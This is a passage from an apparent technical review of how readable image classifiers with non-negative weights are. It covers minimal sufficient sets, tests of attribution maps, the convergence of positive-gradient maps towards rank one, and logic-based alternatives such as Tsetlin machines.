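
$$
0.3\times\text{quiz}+0.6\times\text{exam}+0.1\times\text{homework},
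$$

and an A requires at least 9. If the quiz mark could be anything down to 0, the final mark could fall to 6.5, which is a C, so the quiz stays in the explanation. The exam stays for the same reason. Without any homework the mark is still 9, and a better project could not lower it, so both drop out. The explanation is "10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam".

Their algorithm calls the classifier twice for each feature, once with all the freed features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest, to check that the grade doesn't change in either direction. Image classes such as "car" and "cat" have no order, so the check for images is whether the class score reaches a fixed level. Only the lowest values can make the score fall short, so one evaluation per part is enough.

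Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that looks for sufficient conditions by sampling, on two small tabular datasets. Anchor called the classifier an average of 1,217 times on the bankruptcy risk data and 2,967 times on the diabetes data, while their method called it 24 and 16 times. Anchor's conditions were also insufficient for 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the diabetes cases, meaning the classifier could predict a different class even when the conditions held.

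A minimal set has no superfluous part, but there may be other minimal sets, some of them smaller. If the reader goes through the pixels of the thick L in the opposite order, the upper L remains instead. For the unit with weights of 5, 2 and 2, trying to remove the first input first leaves the other two, while trying to remove it last leaves only that input. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that listing all the minimal sets is hard in general. Even deciding whether their number exceeds half the number of features is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The tree can help because it shows the alternatives directly. In the thick L, the L unit is active at two positions, and each leads to one of the two sets.

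Conversely, the reader can use the same classifier calls to find which removals would bring the score below the level. In the thick L, removing one pixel is enough if it belongs to both Ls, as the second and third pixels of the upright do. Otherwise the reader has to remove one pixel from each L, and there are nine ways to do this.

These guarantees require knowing that the classifier is monotone. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) calls monotonicity generally hard to decide for the Bayesian networks it studies. In a positively constrained network, it is enough to check the weights' signs and the activation and normalisation functions.

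The reader also has to choose carefully how to remove parts. Blurring can brighten dark pixels next to a bright object, so the score may rise. Covering an object with black removes almost nothing if the object is already black, such as a black dog. If the first layer has negative weights, the reader has to switch off entries in that layer's feature maps instead of pixels.

### Why a lead over another class is different

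The deletion method can fail if the criterion is that one class must outscore another. Suppose an image contains fur, a snout and a wheel. Fur and snout each add 2 to the "dog" score, the wheel adds 3 to the "car" score, and there are no other weights.

| Parts kept | Dog | Car | Dog's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, snout, wheel | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Snout, wheel | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Fur, wheel | 2 | 3 | −1 |
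| Fur, snout | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A reader who requires "dog" to keep a positive lead removes the fur, sees the lead drop to −1 and puts the fur back. The same happens with the snout. Removing the wheel raises the lead, so the wheel stays out. The method returns fur and snout, although fur alone also gives "dog" the lead, because the snout was needed only while the wheel was there. Adding a part can also make "dog" lose, since it wins with fur alone but loses with fur and the wheel.

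One way to repair this is to set the fixed level at the competing class's score in the full image. There, "car" scores 3, and removing parts can never raise that score. If the reader requires the dog score to stay above 3, the deletion method again returns fur and snout, and this time the set is minimal. "Dog" is also guaranteed to win no matter which of the removed parts are restored, though this guarantee does not cover adding parts that were not in the full image, such as a second wheel.

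Softmax probabilities have the same problem as leads, so *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* trains a separate yes-or-no decision for each class instead. Its formulas agree completely with the individual outputs on all four of its datasets, but the agreement is slightly less than complete when the classes compete.

### Reading ordinary networks

Tracing a decision in a network without the non-negativity constraint can take a lot of work, as a public challenge showed. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a convolutional network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes by a secret rule, and asked others to find the rule. *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* credits the solution to Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn. They started from the difference between the two class scores and traced it back to a layer of 200 units. Of these, 48 responded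 to images resembling a particular handwritten 1, 31 responded to images resembling its photographic negative, and the other 121 did nothing useful. The network chose class 1 if either of the first two groups was active enough.

At this level the network was a disjunction, because all the units that mattered pushed towards class 1. The negation occurred closer to the image. A detector for the negative of a 1 has to respond to darkness where the 1 has ink, which a network with only non-negative weights cannot do from pixels alone. Finding the exact rule took visualisations of the units and some trial and error, and the rule matched 96.2% of the network's own labels.

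The first removal test, which set the units in the second group to zero, was misleading. Almost every image moved to class 1, because the group's resting contribution was below zero and removing it raised class 1's lead. The units had to be silenced by replacing each activation with its lowest value in the dataset. Silencing the second group this way reduced accuracy to chance on images resembling the negative, while silencing the first group barely affected those images. In a positively constrained ReLU network, zero is the lowest activation, so setting a unit to zero can never raise a class score.

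Negation makes formulas longer as well. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) works with networks built from approximate "and" and "or" nodes. A conjunction with a negative weight to an "or" node counts as evidence when it is false. The construction replaces it with positively weighted conjunctions, one for each combination of inputs that makes the original false. A conjunction of three yes-or-no inputs would need seven replacements.

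Another approach leaves the network unchanged and excludes negation from the explanation. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) treats the classifier as a black box and describes each decision as a disjunction of conjunctions of objects, such as "sofa and coffee table, or fireplace" for "living room". A conjunction qualifies if the class score stays at or above 95% of its original value when everything except the conjunction's objects is blurred.

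Vasu and colleagues start their search from a fully blurred image and reveal one object at a time. The search records any combination of objects that reaches the required level and carries forward only the most promising of the others. It then discards any recorded combination that contains a smaller recorded one. This finds several explanations for one image. To summarise a whole class, a second algorithm repeatedly picks the combination that explains the most remaining images. Because the same objects can appear in images of different classes, Vasu and colleagues also build an ordered list in which the first matching combination decides the class.

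The search relies on the observation that revealing more objects typically raises the score. Vasu and colleagues prove that it finds all the minimal combinations if the score is monotone and the search keeps enough candidates, but an ordinary network does not guarantee a monotone score. Positive weights would guarantee it when the reader removes parts of the image by darkening them, but not by blurring them. An ordinary network may also give a high score partly because something is absent, as with the dog breeds that inhibit one another, and a formula made only of present objects cannot express that. A positively constrained network does not give high scores for that reason.

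The number of alternatives a reader should expect depends on the architecture. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, by Jiang, Khorram and Li, divides the image into a coarse grid, such as seven by seven, and finds minimal sets of squares that preserve 90% of the class probability. The study then removes more squares from each set and counts how many of the smaller combinations still give the class a fairly high probability. Many such combinations indicate *compositional* behaviour, where the network adds up evidence from many places and losing one lowers the probability only slightly. In *disjunctive* behaviour, any of several different small groups of squares is enough.

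The thick L is an extreme case of disjunctive behaviour. It has two sufficient sets, and removing a single pixel from either reduces the score to zero. Jiang and colleagues found that traditional convolutional networks were more disjunctive, while most transformers, which compare patches across the whole image, were more compositional. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, was also more compositional. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network became more disjunctive.

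Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that normalisation mattered more than whether a network used convolution or attention. Batch normalisation made networks more disjunctive, while layer or group normalisation made them more compositional. Of these, only batch normalisation is compatible with monotonicity. A network with non-negative weights may therefore tend towards short conjunctions with many alternatives, although the study tested only networks without this constraint.

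They also show three partial images of a harvester that a network classified with 116%, 117% and 135% of the probability it gave the full image. Removing parts of an image can raise a class's probability in this way, but it cannot raise the class score under the non-negative constraint.

### Where the reading becomes impractical

Even with non-negative weights, tracing a decision through a large network can produce a very large tree. If every unit has ten active inputs, a tree through five layers has 100,000 leaves, many of them repeats. It helps to find a minimal sufficient set first and then trace the reduced image. Since removing parts of the image never raises an activation, units that were inactive in the full image stay inactive in the reduced one, and many of the active units become inactive.

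The lists of conjunctions from the second section also grow much faster when layers are stacked. If a unit requires three features with ten alternative forms each, and the next unit requires three such units, the written-out list has a billion entries. Keeping the tree avoids this growth because the tree stores each group of alternatives once. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* reports that its extraction takes exponential time in the worst case, and shortens the search by deleting small weights and training the network to use few inputs. Deleting weights changes the network, so the extracted formula describes the pruned version. The paper leaves the extension to convolutional layers for future work.

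Even a short tree is hard to use if its branches have no names. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) discusses NeSyFOLD, a system that extracts rules from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary classifier. One of its rules amounts to "kitchen, if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not". Non-negative weights would remove the "not" from such a rule for a class score, but a reader would still have to find out what kernel 54 detects. If the kernel responds to both dogs and cars, tracing it to the image can show which of them activated it in that image, but can't provide a single name that fits the kernel in every image.

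Some networks may have no short formula. Casper's second challenge used a transformer, and he marked Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution as "solved" with an asterisk. They had not recovered the rule behind the labels, but they made a strong case that recovering it was intractable, because the network seemed to fill in labels from nearby examples. A positively constrained network can do something similar by storing a separate conjunction for each training image. A reader could correctly trace any decision such a network makes and learn only which stored example the image matched.

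## Whether the explanations are better

When a tree is too large to read, researchers usually use an attribution map instead. Most of the evidence on whether non-negative weights improve explanations comes from comparing these maps. Nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier used, so researchers judge the maps by indirect tests, and a map can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason.

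### What the tests measure and miss

A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attribution first and records how fast the class score drops. An insertion test adds them to a blank image in the same order and records how fast the score rises. A fast change suggests that the attribution map is faithful, meaning it marks what the network uses. But a photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may change the score. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) mentions a computationally demanding remedy, retraining the network on the damaged images. When other researchers did this, the maps of two popular methods were worse than random ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) adds that the results depend heavily on the cut-off for masking pixels.

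If a deletion test blackens pixels, a positively constrained network's score can only fall or stay level, whatever order the pixels are deleted in. Even a meaningless map produces a falling curve, so how quickly the curve falls is informative only when compared with that of a random map.

Localisation tests measure how much of a map's attribution lies inside an outline of the object, or how often its highest value falls there. A map could therefore pass by tracing the object without using any information from the network. An accurate map of the skin lesion classifiers in the third section would fail, because it would mark the coloured patch beside the lesion that they relied on.

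To test stability, researchers change the image slightly and measure how much the map changes. Even a map that is the same for every image gets a perfect result. In a randomisation test, they replace trained weights with random numbers, usually starting from the last layer. This makes the class scores meaningless, so a map that stays the same cannot explain them, though a map that changes may still be wrong.

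Class sensitivity is how much a map changes when the method explains a different class. Sixt and colleagues point out that low class sensitivity is hard to notice on common datasets because most of their images contain a single object. If an image contains only a dog, a method that marks the dog for every class will still look good. Some similarity between maps is legitimate, though, since two breeds of dog share most of their features.

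User studies can test whether an explanation is usable, for example by asking people to predict how the classifier will respond to an edited image. The results can mislead if people favor maps just because they look sensible. None of the comparisons below included a user study.

### Maps from ordinary networks split in two

Zimmermann and Loho tested maps on their split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18. Their results are about a way of explaining ordinary networks, not about how readable networks are when trained under the constraint.

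SplitCAM and SplitLRP adapt two existing methods. LayerCAM multiplies each activation in a chosen layer by the gradient of the class score and adds up the channels. SplitCAM does much the same with the split network's activations and gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs according to their contributions. SplitLRP applies LRP to the split network.

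The images came from ImageNet-S, which adds exact object outlines to ImageNet photographs. Zimmermann and Loho chose the layer and settings for each method on 50 images, one per class, and tested them on another 566. In the table, "mass" is the share of attribution inside the object, and "peak" is the share of images whose highest value lies inside it. "Deletion" measures the drop in score over the first 20% of pixels deleted, and higher values mean faster drops. "Instability" measures how much the map changes across 25 slightly altered copies of each image, so lower is better.

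| Network and method | Mass | Peak | Deletion | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SplitCAM, middle layer | 0.563 | 0.836 | 2.404 | 1.012 |
| VGG16, SplitCAM, late layer | 0.635 | 0.938 | 1.590 | 0.456 |
| VGG16, LayerCAM, middle layer | 0.576 | 0.798 | 2.474 | 2.656 |
| VGG16, SplitLRP | 0.588 | 0.871 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
| VGG16, ordinary LRP | 0.615 | 0.680 | 1.918 | 0.519 |
| VGG16, random map | 0.425 | 0.458 | 1.585 | – |
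| ResNet18, SplitCAM, late layer | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.233 |
| ResNet18, LayerCAM, late layer | 0.664 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.227 |
| ResNet18, SplitLRP | 0.506 | 0.587 | 0.697 | 0.755 |
| ResNet18, ordinary LRP | 0.656 | 0.852 | 1.737 | 0.521 |
| ResNet18, random map | 0.425 | 0.440 | 1.067 | – |

On VGG16, SplitCAM has advantages over existing methods. In the late layer, its peak fell on the object in 93.8% of images, compared with 88.7% for guided backpropagation, the best existing method. The difference is about 29 images. In the middle layer, SplitCAM nearly matched LayerCAM on deletion and was much more stable. But no single setting achieved both results, and the setting that located objects best was no better than a random map on deletion.

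The gains mostly disappear on ResNet18, where SplitCAM and LayerCAM are practically tied in the late layer. SplitLRP did worse there than ordinary LRP on all four measures. Zimmermann and Loho say that both methods improve on the state of the art for both networks in every category of metric, which is too generous, at least for SplitLRP. The split methods also had more settings to choose from than the existing ones, which gave them more chances to do well.

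The tests can give very different results for the same map. In one control experiment, the researchers scored the object's outline as if it were an attribution map. It got perfect localisation scores, but its deletion score on VGG16 was 1.054, well below the score for random pixels. Replacing random pixels with grey probably damages textures all over the picture, which may affect the network more than losing part of the object does.

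### Whether positive gradients are cleaner

Splitting plausibly helps because, in an ordinary network's gradient, the effects of different paths from a pixel to the score can cancel. Suppose one path contributes 5 and another −4.9, so the gradient is 0.1. If slight noise switches off a unit on the second path, the gradient jumps to 5, a fiftyfold increase. If both contributions are positive, the same change roughly halves the gradient, from 9.9 to 5. Zimmermann and Loho suggest that this explains why their maps are more stable and better focused. They add that when the original gradient jumps, only one of the two streams has to jump with it.

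Measurements on an ordinary VGG-16 fit the argument. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) compared several rules for passing a class score back to the pixels. One rule kept the signs of all contributions, which in this network gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. Half of the attribution in its maps was negative, and it assigned 92% of the score to biases instead of pixels. Another rule kept only positive contributions and assigned 16% to biases.

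Gibaru and Nyiri then blurred patches of 200 photographs, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the difference between the two curves. A faithful map should produce a large difference. The positive rule scored 0.431, the signed rule 0.053 and a random map −0.001. In a separate test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. This switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units and changed the winning position in 2,785 pooling windows. The signed maps changed by 1.5% and the positive ones by 0.06%.

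However, Zimmermann and Loho also found evidence that positive gradients are not inherently better. The table shows their results from using the split gradients without activations as maps of a late layer of VGG16. The factor α from the third section sets how much of a common term they subtract. At α = 0 they subtract nothing, and at α = 0.5 they subtract enough to leave a multiple of the ordinary gradient.

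| α | Mass | Peak | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.543 | 0.898 | 0.616 |
| 0.4 | 0.605 | 0.947 | 0.440 |
| 0.35 | 0.617 | 0.956 | 0.238 |
| 0.3 | 0.535 | 0.889 | 0.334 |
| 0 | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.028 |

The unmodified positive gradients were by far the most stable, but their peak fell on the object less often than a random map's did. Treating max pooling differently raised this rate from 40.1% to 64.1%, still far below the ordinary gradient's 89.8%. The best maps came from subtracting much, but not all, of the common term. Positive gradients therefore seem to contain useful information mixed with a large component that has little to do with the object.

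### Why maps for different classes grow alike

Such a component is what one would expect from multiplying many positive matrices. To compute a gradient, software starts with a vector that selects a class and multiplies it by one matrix per layer on the way down to the image. Take a network with two classes and two units in every layer, where each layer multiplies by

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
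A^5=\begin{pmatrix}122&121\\121&122\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The columns are the maps for the two classes. After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so each class has two thirds of its attribution on a different unit. After five layers they are (122, 121) and (121, 122), so the attribution is split 50.2% to 49.8% for one class and the reverse for the other. The cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rises from 0.8 to 0.99997.

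With more layers, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. The maps for all classes then have the same pattern and differ only in scale. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, so they look the same for every class.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the layers need not all be the same. If $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are non-negative matrices that approach a limit, then

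$$
\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=c\,\gamma^{\top},
$$

where $c$ is the common pattern and $\gamma$ contains the scales. The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two orthogonal columns. The columns of the first matrix form a cone, every further product stays inside it, and under these conditions the cone keeps shrinking until only one direction remains.

Negative entries can reverse the effect. Five layers with

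$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

turn (122, 121) into (243, 0) and (121, 122) into (0, 243), which separates the classes completely. No non-negative matrix can do this. To produce a zero from two positive numbers it would need a row of zeros, and that row would also erase the second entry of the other map.

Sixt and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks, using methods that change how a score is passed backwards through them. On VGG-16, the rule that keeps only positive contributions gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet images. For the affected methods, the structural similarity was close to 1, the value for identical pictures, while for other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance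 influence each other, gave different maps for different classes. When the researchers removed this interaction, its maps became alike too.

Gibaru and Nyiri found the same weakness in the positive rule, which had done so well in their other tests. On 50 photographs, they compared how the maps for the two highest-scoring classes ranked the pixels. The rank correlation was 1.00 for the positive rule and 0.76 for the signed one. A map can therefore mark pixels that matter to the network, and stay stable under noise, without helping a reader see why the network preferred one class to another. A rule whose maps were 20% negative also had a correlation of 1.00, so a few negative values were not enough to solve the problem.

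Zimmermann and Loho ran a randomisation test on networks with non-negative weights. They replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG16 with random numbers and recomputed the maps. SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with correlations of at least 0.999, although the class scores had become meaningless. They attribute this to the growth of gradients under non-negative weights. The correlations for SplitCAM and the gradient maps, which both use the subtraction described above, fell to between 0.10 and 0.73. Zimmermann and Loho describe these methods as more sensitive to the weights than all the existing ones. This is true for structural similarity, but several existing methods changed at least as much by rank correlation.

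### Whether constrained training avoids the problem

Applying the rank-one result to networks trained with non-negative weights is an inference. Sixt and colleagues studied networks with mixed signs, and report that the plain gradient does not converge in them. In a positively constrained network, however, the plain gradient is itself a product of non-negative matrices:

$$
\nabla_x s_k=W_1^{\top}M_1W_2^{\top}M_2\cdots W_n^{\top}e_k,
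$$

where $e_k$ selects class $k$, the $W_l$ are the weights, and each $M_l$ contains a 1 for every active ReLU unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The question is whether trained weights and ReLU units can keep the product away from rank one.

ReLU gating is less effective than it seems at keeping the gradients of different classes distinct. The zeros in $M_l$ depend on the image but not on the class, so the gradients of all classes pass through the same active units. Gating keeps two classes' gradients distinct only if those units happen to form separate paths from each class to the image.

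Sparse weights can keep the routes for different classes separate. If every layer multiplies by 2 and connects each unit only to its counterpart in the next layer, the maps for two classes stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), apart from scale. The theorem excludes this case because the columns are orthogonal. But the separation has to be nearly perfect. If a weight of 0.1 is added between the two routes, 80% of each map's attribution is on its own unit after five layers, and only 57% after twenty. Classes with common parts, such as 3 and 8, will share routes. Convolution slows the mixing because each unit connects only to nearby positions, but Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence in ResNet-50.

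Zheng and colleagues also question the rank-one explanation, because it does not cover some methods with the same insensitivity to random weights. Guided backpropagation, for example, does not multiply non-negative matrices. Zheng and colleagues argue that all these methods add up the weights of active units, which makes their maps resemble the input. Even an untrained network with random weights can therefore produce a map that reproduces much of the picture. The researchers' proof assumes weights that point equally in all directions, which is impossible for non-negative weights.

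Zheng and colleagues also set most of the weights in the upper layers of an ordinary VGG16 to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them largely intact. The researchers take this as evidence against the rank-one account, under which changes to the top layers should not matter. But removing so many weights creates zero columns, which the theorem excludes. The experiment shows that extreme sparsity can change a map, but not that sparse networks give different maps for different classes.

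Zimmermann and Loho's MNIST networks provide a more direct test because they were trained under the constraint. One was a convolutional network with non-negative weights in every layer but the first. Its gradients for the correct class looked convincing. They were mostly positive on the strokes and negative on the background, and they picked out the hole in a 0 and the gaps in a 3. But the gradients pointed in the same direction for every class, as the rank-one argument predicts.

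The free first layer does not prevent this. If the non-negative layers above it send down the same pattern for every class, the first layer produces the same map for every class, though that map can contain both positive and negative pixels. The network can still classify accurately because its decision depends on the differences between the scores. In the two-unit example, subtracting (121, 122) from (122, 121) gives (1, −1), which shows that the first unit favours one class and the second unit favours the other. To see why the network chose 3 over 8, a reader could likewise look at the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

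Networks trained as the difference of two constrained networks did give class-dependent maps. On a picture of a 3, the gradients of the part that responds to ink were strongest for class 3 and followed the strokes most closely for that class. For class 1, no gradient reached the display threshold. Some of this variation could be a difference in scale, which a rank-one product allows. But the other part marked gaps in the 3 for classes such as 8 (see the third section), which suggests that the patterns differ too. Even if each of the two networks had only one pattern, mixing the two patterns in different proportions would give each class its own map.

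Zimmermann and Loho report neither a similarity score between classes nor deletion or localisation scores for the MNIST models, so the match with the rank-one prediction is suggestive but not conclusive. The guarantees for sufficient sets in the previous section still hold because they depend on monotonicity, not gradients, but if two class scores rise and fall almost together, their sufficient sets may also be hard to tell apart.

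Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) had earlier built the contrast between classes into the constraint. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, they trained networks to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. Three convolutional layers fed two units, A and B, and a further hidden layer turned these into the probabilities of the two digits. Raising A could only make the first digit more likely and the second less likely, and raising B could only do the opposite. The weights could be negative. Training penalised slopes in the wrong direction, and an optimisation program then searched for the worst slope over all possible inputs. If it could not rule out a violation, Liu and colleagues increased the penalty and trained again.

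Removing the top 5% of pixels in the monotone network's gradient map for unit A turned the picture of a 2 into something like a 7. Similar changes occurred from 8 to 3 and from 7 to 1. When the map came from a network with the same architecture but no monotonicity constraint, removing the top pixels made little difference to how the picture looked. The monotone networks also withstood adversarial attacks better, with almost the same accuracy on clean images.

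The comparison is again by eye, without an explanation score. Monotonicity applied only from two learned units upward, and the convolutional layers that produced the map could use negative weights. The network behind the maps that changed one digit into another could therefore still subtract, both within its convolutions and between its two classes.

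## Whether the positive sign or something else makes a classifier readable

The monotone digit networks just described gave convincing maps even though they could still subtract, so the sign of the weights may matter less for readability than is usually thought. Networks with non-negative weights often have few active connections as well, and some readable classifiers rely instead on exact rules or a very simple last layer. Sparse connections, exact rules and a simple last layer are all possible with negative weights.

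### Fewer connections

A unit with five inputs is easier to describe than one with 500, whatever the signs of the weights. Clipping tends to remove connections because it sets negative weights to zero.

The constraint also stops one unit from cancelling another's response to a pattern. Suppose a score should depend on pattern A but not on pattern B, and there are two hidden units, $u_1=A+B$ and $u_2=B$. With signed weights, the score can be $u_1-u_2=A$. With non-negative weights $p$ and $q$, it is $pA+(p+q)B$, and B drops out only if both weights are zero, so the network needs a unit that responds to A alone. In general, B's influence on a score is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each path through the network, and this sum is zero only if every term is zero, so units tend to specialise.

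A softmax classifier can partly avoid the pressure on its units to specialise. If it scores one class with $A+B$ and another with $B$, softmax depends only on the difference, $A$, so the network can keep a unit that mixes $A$ and $B$. The pressure is stronger when each output has to be right by itself.

That is the case in *Deep in the Bowel*, where a network with 70 hidden units predicts the amounts of many metabolites from the abundance of gut bacteria. The table compares its results with those of a sparse linear model. "Correlation" is between the predicted and measured amounts for the ten best-predicted metabolites. "Stability" measures how similar the surviving connections are when the model trains on different parts of the data.

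| Model | Connections | Correlation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | about 130,000 | 0.74 | – |
| Pruned network | 6,500 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Pruned network, non-negative | 4,090 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Sparse linear model | 6,143 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse linear model, non-negative | 4,417 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Before training, pruning estimates how much each connection affects the error and keeps only the most important ones. It removed about 95% of the connections, and clipping then removed 37% of the rest without reducing accuracy. The constraint made the network sparser, but pruning removed far more connections and doesn't need positive weights. The paper credits the two together with better stability, although stability fell when clipping was added. It also doesn't compare networks with equal numbers of connections, which would separate the effect of the sign from that of sparsity.

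The contributions can be negative, although the paper claims they are always positive. The model's inputs are logarithms of each microbe's abundance relative to an average over the sample. A microbe rarer than this average has a negative input, so a positive weight gives it a negative contribution. An increase in one microbe also raises the average, which lowers the inputs for all the others.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits*, counted inactive units instead of missing connections. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,000 units on MNIST, clipping the weights into those layers but not the weights into the class scores. On average, 380, 88 and 998 units stayed active in the three layers, compared with 805, 884 and 854 without the constraint. Test accuracy was 92.60% with the constraint and 99.53%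 without it. The exact loss is uncertain, because they also report an F1 score of 0.97 for the constrained network, which is hard to reconcile with 92.60%. (F1 combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

The constraint did not reduce accuracy on every task. On sorting noisy lists of numbers by their mean, accuracy was 99.55% with the constraint and 99.62% without it. On simulated odours, the constrained network was more accurate, at 78.65% against 76.56%.

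They attribute the inactive units more to training than to specialisation. All weights start between 0.01 and 0.2, and at first the network predicts the same class for every input. The error signal then passes back through positive weights, which amplify it, and many weights shrink together. Units that become inactive stay that way because an inactive ReLU passes back no gradient.

The starting weights may have made this worse. They average 0.105, so a layer with 1,000 inputs multiplies a constant signal by 105, which is the explosion described in the fourth section. Zimmermann and Loho started with small weights, and their fully constrained perceptron lost only about 0.1 points on the same digits.

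Having 88 active units instead of 884 gives a reader fewer units to interpret, but it doesn't make each one easier to interpret. Representing ten digits with fewer units could also force each unit to respond to several unrelated patterns. Liu and colleagues report how many units remain active but don't report what each one detects.

### Exact rules that allow "not"

A Tsetlin machine directly learns logical rules, called clauses. Its inputs are yes-or-no values, and the inputs and their negations are called literals. Each clause joins some of these literals with "and". To choose them, the clause has a counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, for every literal. Training feedback moves the counter up or down, and the clause includes the literal if the counter ends up in the upper half of its range.

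In the convolutional version, a clause describes a small patch and is true if any patch in the image matches it. Some literals describe the patch's position, such as "beyond row 3". A clause that includes this literal and the negation of "beyond row 10" applies only to rows 4 to 10. Each true clause then adds its weight to a class's score or subtracts it. If a wheel clause adds 3 to the "car" score, a windscreen clause adds 2 and a wing clause subtracts 4, a picture that matches all three clauses gets a "car" score of 1.

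Negation therefore enters both within clauses and through votes against a class. Within a clause, it is compatible with positive weights because it works like the complement channel from the third section. Votes against a class are not compatible, because they let a detected pattern lower the score.

*A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.5% accuracy on MNIST with 2,500 clauses and ten-by-ten patches. This matches the median of Zimmermann and Loho's fully constrained convolutional network, so neither approach is clearly more accurate on MNIST.

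They also tested the method on CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling". With 25,000 clauses and three-by-three patches, the Tsetlin machine averaged 86.50% accuracy on seven attributes, compared with 88.82% for ResNet50. They used a balanced subset of the data because Tsetlin machines are highly sensitive to uneven class sizes.

A person can read any one of these clauses but hardly all 25,000, so Shende and colleagues combine the matching clauses into a picture. For digits, red marks where the clauses require ink and blue marks where they require its absence. The picture shows more than a heatmap does, but combining the clauses hides which literals belong together. It also includes only clauses that vote for the class, so it doesn't show the votes against the class that could explain a low score.

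Neural disjunctive normal form models, the networks of "and" and "or" nodes from the fifth section, also end up with exact rules, but they start from ordinary trainable weights. In an example from *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, an "and" node has weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, inputs of 1 for present and −1 for absent, and a bias of −12. If every input matches the sign of its weight, the total is 18 − 12 = 6. The total falls to 2 if one input with a small weight doesn't match, to −2 if two don't, and to −6 if one input with a large weight doesn't.

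The node therefore requires the first and fifth inputs to be absent and at least two of three other conditions to hold: the second input is absent, the third is absent, and the fourth is present. An older translation method rounds every weight to −6, 0 or 6, so its rule here would require all five conditions. The newer method splits the node into three exact rules, one for each pair of those three conditions. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the older method lowered the F1 score by 0.316 and the newer one by 0.029.

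The rules can be short. For a diabetes dataset, the model needed about 28 rules averaging two conditions each, while a decision tree had more than 31,000 branches. The rules had an F1 score of 0.861, and the tree had 0.871. These experiments used tabular data and simulated gene networks, not images. The time to split a node also grows exponentially with its number of inputs. Still, the example shows that a model can be read exactly without positive weights. Replacing "present" with "absent" in four of the inputs would make all five weights positive but wouldn't shorten the rules.

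*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* also lets a weight stand for the absence of a feature. Its network learned to recognise when × has won a game of noughts and crosses, and recovered the rules exactly. Those rules list the eight winning lines of three crosses without using "not", so a network that allows negation can still produce explanations without it.

### "No wheel" or a list of alternatives

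Whether negation makes an explanation harder to check depends on how much of the image the reader has to search. A reader can confirm "a wheel is present" by looking at the wheel marked in the explanation, but has to check the whole image to confirm "no wheel is present". An absence is easier to check when it is confined to one place, such as a single blank pixel beside an L.

The convolutional Tsetlin machine treats a feature's absence from one patch differently from its absence from the whole picture. A clause is true if any patch matches, so a negated literal can only mean that some patch has one feature and lacks another. For the absence of wheels from the whole picture to matter, the machine needs a clause that detects wheels and votes against the class.

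Positive alternatives avoid the search but can be much longer. If an object has one of ten colours, "not red" becomes a list of nine. If it also has one of ten shapes and must not be round, listing every permitted combination takes 81 entries. Separate lists for colour and shape need only nine entries each, but together they are still longer than "not red and not round". The colour list also becomes incomplete if a new colour appears.

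*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a toy example. One class contains clip-art pictures with a sun or a dog, and the other contains pictures with neither. The first class is easy to describe by what its pictures contain, but the second can't be described that way unless all its pictures share something else. A classifier with non-negative weights could handle this case like that of the green pixel in the third section, by giving the second class a small score for the scenery found in every picture. The explanation for the second class would then be "scenery", although the real reason is that the sun and the dog are missing.

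"No sun and no dog" is surely the better explanation here. For a wheel detector in one known place, though, a positive description is easier to check. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) states that negative reasoning significantly hinders interpretability, but the measures it reports are based on the models' features and weights, not on how well people understand them. A fair test would have people predict decisions from both kinds of explanation, with the same number of conditions in each.

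### A readable last layer

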